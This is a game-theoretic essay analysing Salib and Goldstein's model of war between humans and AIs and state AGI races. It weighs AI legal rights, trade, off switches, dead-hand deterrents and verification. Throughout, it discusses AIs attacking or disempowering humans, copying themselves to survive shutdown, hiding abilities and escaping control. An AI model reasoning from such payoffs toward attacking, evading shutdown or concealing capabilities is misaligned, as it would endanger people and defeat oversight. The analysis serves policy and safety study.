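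| Attackers lack legitimacy | Some weaknesses affect a system as a whole |

Lohn considers how each factor would change as AI improves, from its present state to systems that exceed what now look like hard limits. He finds no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense overall. For example, an AI that carried out an attack faster would leave defenders less time to notice it, but an AI that watched a network constantly would help defenders make better use of their ability to observe it.

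Counting the arguments on each side does not show which side is stronger, since one large advantage can outweigh eight small ones. Lohn describes his assessments as preliminary and uncertain. He reached them by reviewing the literature and reasoning about each argument, not by measuring attacks and defenses.

A cost ratio would be hard to calculate even without AI. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million. The balance also depends on who is attacking and who is defending. A large bank can pay specialists to watch its network day and night, while a small company can't, and a national intelligence service has abilities that an amateur with downloaded tools lacks. Many writers believe that offense has the advantage in cyberspace, but Lohn finds no consensus. Cyberattacks played a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine,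 which gives some support to the view that their military value has been exaggerated.

He also reviews 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog compiled. Several bear more on the incentive to strike first than on offense advantage, including the claims that cyber capabilities are short-lived, that surprise matters more than in other kinds of conflict, and that victims struggle to identify an attacker quickly. If a defender may soon fix a flaw, an attacker has a reason to exploit it now. If the victim can't tell who attacked, the probability of retaliation, *s* in the earlier formula, is low. Cyberattacks could therefore create pressure to move first even if most did little damage.

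Tests of how well AI systems can break into computers provide useful warnings, but testing attack alone does not measure the offense-defense balance. In the example with ten flaws, suppose each side's effort starts at 5, so the attacker can expect 2.5 usable flaws. A new AI tool then lets anyone who uses it raise their effort to 8. If an evaluator gives the tool only to the attacker, the expected number of usable flaws rises to 4, which looks like a gain for offense. If defenders use the tool as well, the number falls to 1.6, below the original 2.5.

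Both results could be true at different times. If attackers get the tool first, or if defenders find flaws but take months to repair them, the number may stay near 4 for a while. Measuring the balance requires a test that varies what both sides have, counts what each spends, and includes the time needed to repair systems and recover from an attack. Evidence that AI can find and fix flaws is therefore incomplete unless attackers in the test can use AI too.

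### Humans and AIs as opponents

Nobody has measured the balance between humans and AIs in the kind of war that Salib and Goldstein describe. No such war has happened, so nobody can apply Fearon's method, which relies on past wars. The historical studies concern governments with armies and borders. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio measures the cost of taking territory, but the aim in the human-AI model is to disempower the other side permanently, which might require taking little territory or almost all of it.

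Evidence about cyberattacks only partly shows whether offense has the advantage in a conflict between humans and an AI. Breaking into a network is different from defeating a society that can disconnect machines, cut off their electricity and repair the damage. A human attack on an AI may not resemble a cyberattack either, because the AI's owner can switch it off directly while it runs only on the owner's computers. The difficulty of attacking someone else's network starts to matter if the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

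A single number cannot describe both sides' chances. An AI that was good at breaking into computers might be more likely to succeed in attacking humans, and more likely to survive a human attack by spreading copies of itself. This would raise *a* for AIs and lower it for humans. In Fearon's terms, that would be a change in the balance of power rather than an advantage for offense, so it would not support a symmetric matrix in which whichever side attacks first is very likely to win.

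To justify such a matrix, a modeler would need separate evidence that humans could reliably disable AIs that were not already attacking, and that those AIs could reliably disempower humans who were not attacking them. Demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities bear mainly on the second claim. Without evidence for both, the modeler can only try a range of values for each side's chance of success and report which game each combination produces.

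## Changing the payoffs so that peace can hold

Peace can last only if R is at least as high as T for both sides. A reform can raise R by making peace more valuable, or lower T by making an attack achieve less. Raising S reduces the incentive to strike out of fear, but does not make a peaceful opponent less tempting to attack. Most proposals change several payoffs at once, and some change them for only one side.

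### Raising S with a right not to be deleted

Salib and Goldstein consider two kinds of legal rights for AIs. The first kind, basic negative rights, would protect an AI from the worst things its owner could do to it, such as deleting it or changing its goals without its consent. The owner could still make it work full time on the owner's projects. Other scholars have proposed such rights in case AIs can suffer, but Salib and Goldstein ask only whether the rights would make people safer.

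In their model of this law, humans either exploit AIs or ignore them, and AIs either attack or obey. The AIs' payoff comes first.

| Basic negative rights | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

The law transfers 1500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit obedient AIs. This changes only the lower left cell of the original matrix, where AIs got 0 and humans got 5000. AIs that expect exploitation now obey, because they get 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking. Humans exploit obedient AIs, because they get 3500 by exploiting them and 3000 by ignoring them. The only equilibrium is that humans exploit and AIs obey, so nobody attacks.

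This peace is odd because it depends on humans exploiting the AIs. If humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs could get a payoff of 5000 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that greater altruism would make people less safe under this law.

The result also depends heavily on T. The transfer must exceed 1000, or AIs would rather attack. It must also leave humans with more than 3000, or they would rather ignore the AIs, which would then attack. When T is 5000, any transfer between 1000 and 2000 meets both conditions. When T is 3999, no transfer does, because giving up more than 1000 leaves humans with less than 3000. Making attacks less rewarding can therefore stop the remedy from working. The remedy works only when T is above 4000, while peace without such a law becomes an equilibrium only when T is 3000 or less.

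Salib and Goldstein conclude that in such cases these rights may have no effect. That is too strong, because they consider only equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. If both sides can randomize, the protection weakens gradually as T falls below 4000. With a transfer of 1001, there is an equilibrium in which AIs attack about 0.2 percent of the time when T is 3999 and about a third of the time when T is 3500.

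Credibility is a more serious problem, because humans could grant the rights, wait for a good moment and then attack. If a broken promise would leave obedient AIs with nothing, obeying is worth 1500 times the probability that humans keep their word. AIs should therefore attack if they think humans are more than one third likely to break the promise. A more generous law would give AIs more reason to risk obeying, but it would also take more from humans and so give them more reason to repeal it. If AIs are growing stronger, humans also have a preventive motive to attack before the balance shifts.

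### Raising R through trade

Salib and Goldstein have more hope for giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm under tort law, which corporations already hold. An AI needs computing power to pursue its goals, and people own the computers, so it might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

Without enforceable contracts, this trade is a small prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 from an honest exchange, but 5 by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. If a court makes the cheating side pay damages, that 5 falls to 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain. Property rights stop the AI's owner from seizing what it earns, and tort rights stop people from dictating terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

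No court could enforce a promise not to start a war for control of everything, but courts can enforce small exchanges, and the two sides can keep making them. An attacker gains 5000 but ends the trade. If each exchange earns each side 3, each has earned 5001 after 1,667 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein reduce the combined game to this matrix.

| Contract rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
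| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5000 | Over 5000 each |

R is now greater than T for both sides, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. Humans also have their own reason to keep the promise, since they profit from the trade.

The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds were needed, but this is true only if the players are patient enough. If a player values each exchange at δ times the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3000, so no number of rounds is enough.

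The patience this requires depends on how long a round lasts. If a round lasts a day, a player must value a benefit a year away at about 80 percent of the same benefit today. If a round lasts a year, the player must be almost indifferent to delay. A risk that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience, so even a perfectly patient player would need that risk to be below 0.06 percent per round.

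The model understates the value of peace by dropping the 3000 that each side originally got from pursuing its own projects in peace. If trading partners keep that 3000, trade has to add only 2000, which requires 667 rounds without discounting or a discount factor δ above 0.9985 with it.

The model makes peace look too easy by fixing an attacker's total payoff at 5000, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned from earlier trade. The article's appendix shows the effect in a three-round example, where each round of trade adds 4 and a successful attack sets the total at 10. Three rounds of trade earn 12, so attacking in the last round is worse than trading. But an attacker would not lose the benefit of vaccines it had already used or computations it had already run. If it kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds and gained another 10, it would attack in the last round. Its opponent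 would foresee this and attack earlier, and the trade would never start.

If players keep their past gains, peace can hold only while future trade is worth more than an attack. There can be no known final round, as Salib and Goldstein accept in a footnote, so people must always have something to sell.

They argue that this could last long after AIs surpass people at every task, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might need only half an hour to do her own tax return. She should still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because she could bill $500 in that time. Likewise, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable.

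The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also need. An AI limited by energy would have a reason to seize the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". Even expecting such a shortage could be dangerous, because if both sides could predict when human work would stop being worth buying, that date would act as the known final round of a repeated game.

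Some evidence from human societies supports the trade argument. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite a randomized trial by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither the review nor the trial tests what happens when one attack could permanently remove a trading partner, as in the model.

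### Whether both sides would choose to trade

Trade makes peace an equilibrium, but it does not remove the other one. A side that expects an attack still gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium too. With T at 5000, P at 1000 and S at 0, the earlier formula for fear of attack becomes

q* = (R − 5000) / (R − 4000).

Here q* is the highest chance of being attacked at which a side would still choose to trade.

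| Value of trade (R) | Rounds needed without discounting | δ needed if trade is endless | Tolerable risk of attack (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 1,667 | Just above 0.9994 | 0.1% |
| 6000 | 2,000 | 0.9995 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3,334 | 0.9997 | 83% |

When trade is barely more valuable than attacking, a 1 in 500 chance of being attacked is enough to start a war. With another 333 rounds of expected trade, that chance would have to reach 50 percent. Modelers should therefore report how far the value of trade (R) exceeds the value of attacking (T), as well as whether it does.

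Salib and Goldstein recognize that the resulting game is a stag hunt. They argue that trade is the rational choice because it has a far higher payoff and is risk-dominant, meaning that it is better against an opponent equally likely to trade or attack. By the formula, trade is risk-dominant only when R is above 6000. In their appendix's example, trade yields 12, an unopposed attack 10, mutual attack 2 and being attacked 0. q* is therefore exactly 50 percent, so neither outcome is risk-dominant, although they say in the appendix that trade is.

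Salib and Goldstein add that the law could help the two sides coordinate. By granting AIs rights, humans would show that they understood the gains from trade and intended to pursue them. One objection, from realist theories of international relations, is that law has little effect on what powerful actors do. Another, based on Robert Ellickson's work on disputes between neighbors, is that cooperation can emerge without law, so AIs would get these rights anyway if the rights were useful. They reply that judges and companies will go on treating AIs as property until the law changes, and that informal norms work best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly.

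They favor granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could then take everything the AIs produced, so choosing to trade instead would be a costly and therefore believable signal. They also argue that early rights would not trap humanity, because people would unite to override those rights if AIs did something frightening. But rights are less reassuring to AIs if people can easily withdraw them.

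### When trade makes AIs more powerful

An AI that can own property could use it to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein think this would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful AI used its rights to become so strong that it neither feared people nor gained from trading with them. They argue that rights would at worst delay a war that was otherwise nearly certain, although the delay could make that war harder for humans to win.

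That reply assumes the original game is a prisoner's dilemma. If offense is weaker than the published matrix implies, humans and AIs might have stayed at peace without the rights, and granting them could create a new danger. The case for rights therefore depends on the same estimates of success and damage as the prediction of war.

To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight or investing in weapons and political influence. AIs might have to log how they used computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Because a violation might cause no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how much it helped an AI escape control. Fines would deter AIs to some extent because an AI with property would have something to lose, unlike one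 that already expected deletion.

They would also deny AIs rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement. Privacy could let AIs hide new abilities and make it harder for the two sides to agree on who would win a war. Unlimited copying could change the balance of power very quickly.

These duties would hold back the power shift only as long as people could detect and punish violations. An AI that expected to escape enforcement soon would have less reason to obey, and people who suspected this would have a stronger reason to attack first.

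### Lowering T with off switches and threats to destroy resources

Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people invest in defenses against AIs. Even an unreliable off switch could help. If it stopped an AI attack with probability w and left the AIs with nothing, their expected payoff from attacking peaceful humans would be 5000(1 − w). That is less than their original payoff of 3000 from peace when w exceeds 40 percent.

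However, people could also use the switch to attack first. It would make such an attack more likely to succeed, and AIs could not tell from the switch alone whether people meant to use it only in defense.

A "dead hand" avoids part of this problem. The name comes from a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons after the country's leaders had been killed. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs took over. They expect this to hurt AIs more than people, who use less specialized chips for most purposes. Such a system would make victory less valuable to AIs without making a human attack more effective. But a false alarm could destroy a valuable industry, and AIs planning an attack would try to disable the system first.

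Neither defense reduces what humans gain by attacking, so neither would prevent war in the original game. Such defenses therefore work best alongside trade or another arrangement that gives humans a reason to keep the peace.

Protecting essential services could also help by raising S for humans. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants responded to an imagined robot insurgency. They prioritized resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis. The exercises recorded participants' judgments and did not measure how much such preparations would improve the odds.

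### The AGI Rideout strategy for states

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, applies a similar idea to competition between states. They worry that governments will race all out for AGI in the belief that whoever gets it first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy would have the United States prepare to avoid disaster however the race went.

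In this preparation, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolved. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They also want to avoid disrupting American technological progress and to preserve leaders' options in a world with advanced AI.

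Resilience makes an attack on American AI facilities less effective, which lowers T for the attacker and raises S for the United States. Countermeasures reduce what a rival could gain by reaching AGI first. In the earlier illustration of Root's game, sabotage was worthwhile only if it shifted an advantage of more than 2 from the victim to the saboteur. If better protection on both sides cuts that advantage from 3 to 1, neither state has a reason to sabotage the other.

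Protecting only one side gives a different result. Suppose American sabotage still shifts 3 but Chinese sabotage now shifts only 1. The United States then sabotages China whatever China does, and China's best response is to do nothing. China could see American resilience as preparation for an attack. If it expected the new protections to take several years, it would also have a preventive reason to strike before they were ready.

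Resilience also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues favor, because the threat of sabotage works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Restraint matters because a state that hardens its data centers while racing for dominance gives its rival little reason to feel safer.

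Countermeasures don't have to be as advanced as the weapons they are meant to defeat. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon lists several defenses against an AI-enabled first strike: decoys, randomization, computers isolated from outside networks, and alternative ways of delivering nuclear weapons. He thinks an attacker could not test its plan realistically against all of them. If he is right, a state could keep its second-strike capability even after losing the AI race.

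Mueller's chapter in the same collection describes other ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects. Besides protecting its facilities, a state can threaten to retaliate, or it can make peace more attractive by offering transparency or shared technology. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which is difficult after a cyberattack, covert sabotage or an assassination. Protection can also conflict with transparency, because concealing a data center to make it harder to destroy also makes it harder to convince a rival that nothing threatening is happening inside.

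### Verification and warning

Verification can lower each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. That alone cannot make peace hold in the original human-AI game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, but it could help once trade has raised the payoff from mutual peace (R) above the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent (T).

Between states, inspectors would need to tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, think this would be very hard because civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often work the same way. Verifying limits would require intrusive monitoring of military and commercial secrets. A rival could use the same access to learn what to steal or where to strike.

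One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognize instead of trying to limit all AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies' reasons to join would include higher prices from governments and access to markets closed to nonmembers. This could move AI toward the safer of Jervis's situations, in which states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. But the labels would have to be hard to fake, and civilian systems would have to be hard to convert for military use. Otherwise the standards could create false confidence and make a surprise attack easier.

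Even an honest inspection can backfire if its results are unreliable. As a made-up example, suppose a government attacks whenever it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to attack. An inspection detects 80 percent of real preparations but raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the rival is peaceful.

| Suspicion before inspection | Without inspection | After a clean report | After an alarm |
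|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Attacks | Suspicion falls to 9%, waits | Suspicion rises to 77%, attacks |
| 10% | Waits | Suspicion falls to 2%, waits | Suspicion rises to 47%, attacks |

The inspection helps the more suspicious government, which would otherwise have attacked for certain. But if a government begins with only 10 percent suspicion, the inspection exposes a peaceful rival that was previously safe to a 10 percent chance of attack because of a false alarm. If the rival knows this, it may become more likely to strike first.

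Resilience makes such errors less dangerous. The 20 percent threshold would apply, for example, if a government would lose 250 by attacking a peaceful rival (R − T) and 1000 by waiting when the rival attacks (P − S). If better protection raised S by 750, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and the less suspicious government would keep waiting even after an alarm. It could use the time to disconnect vulnerable systems and check whether the warning was real.
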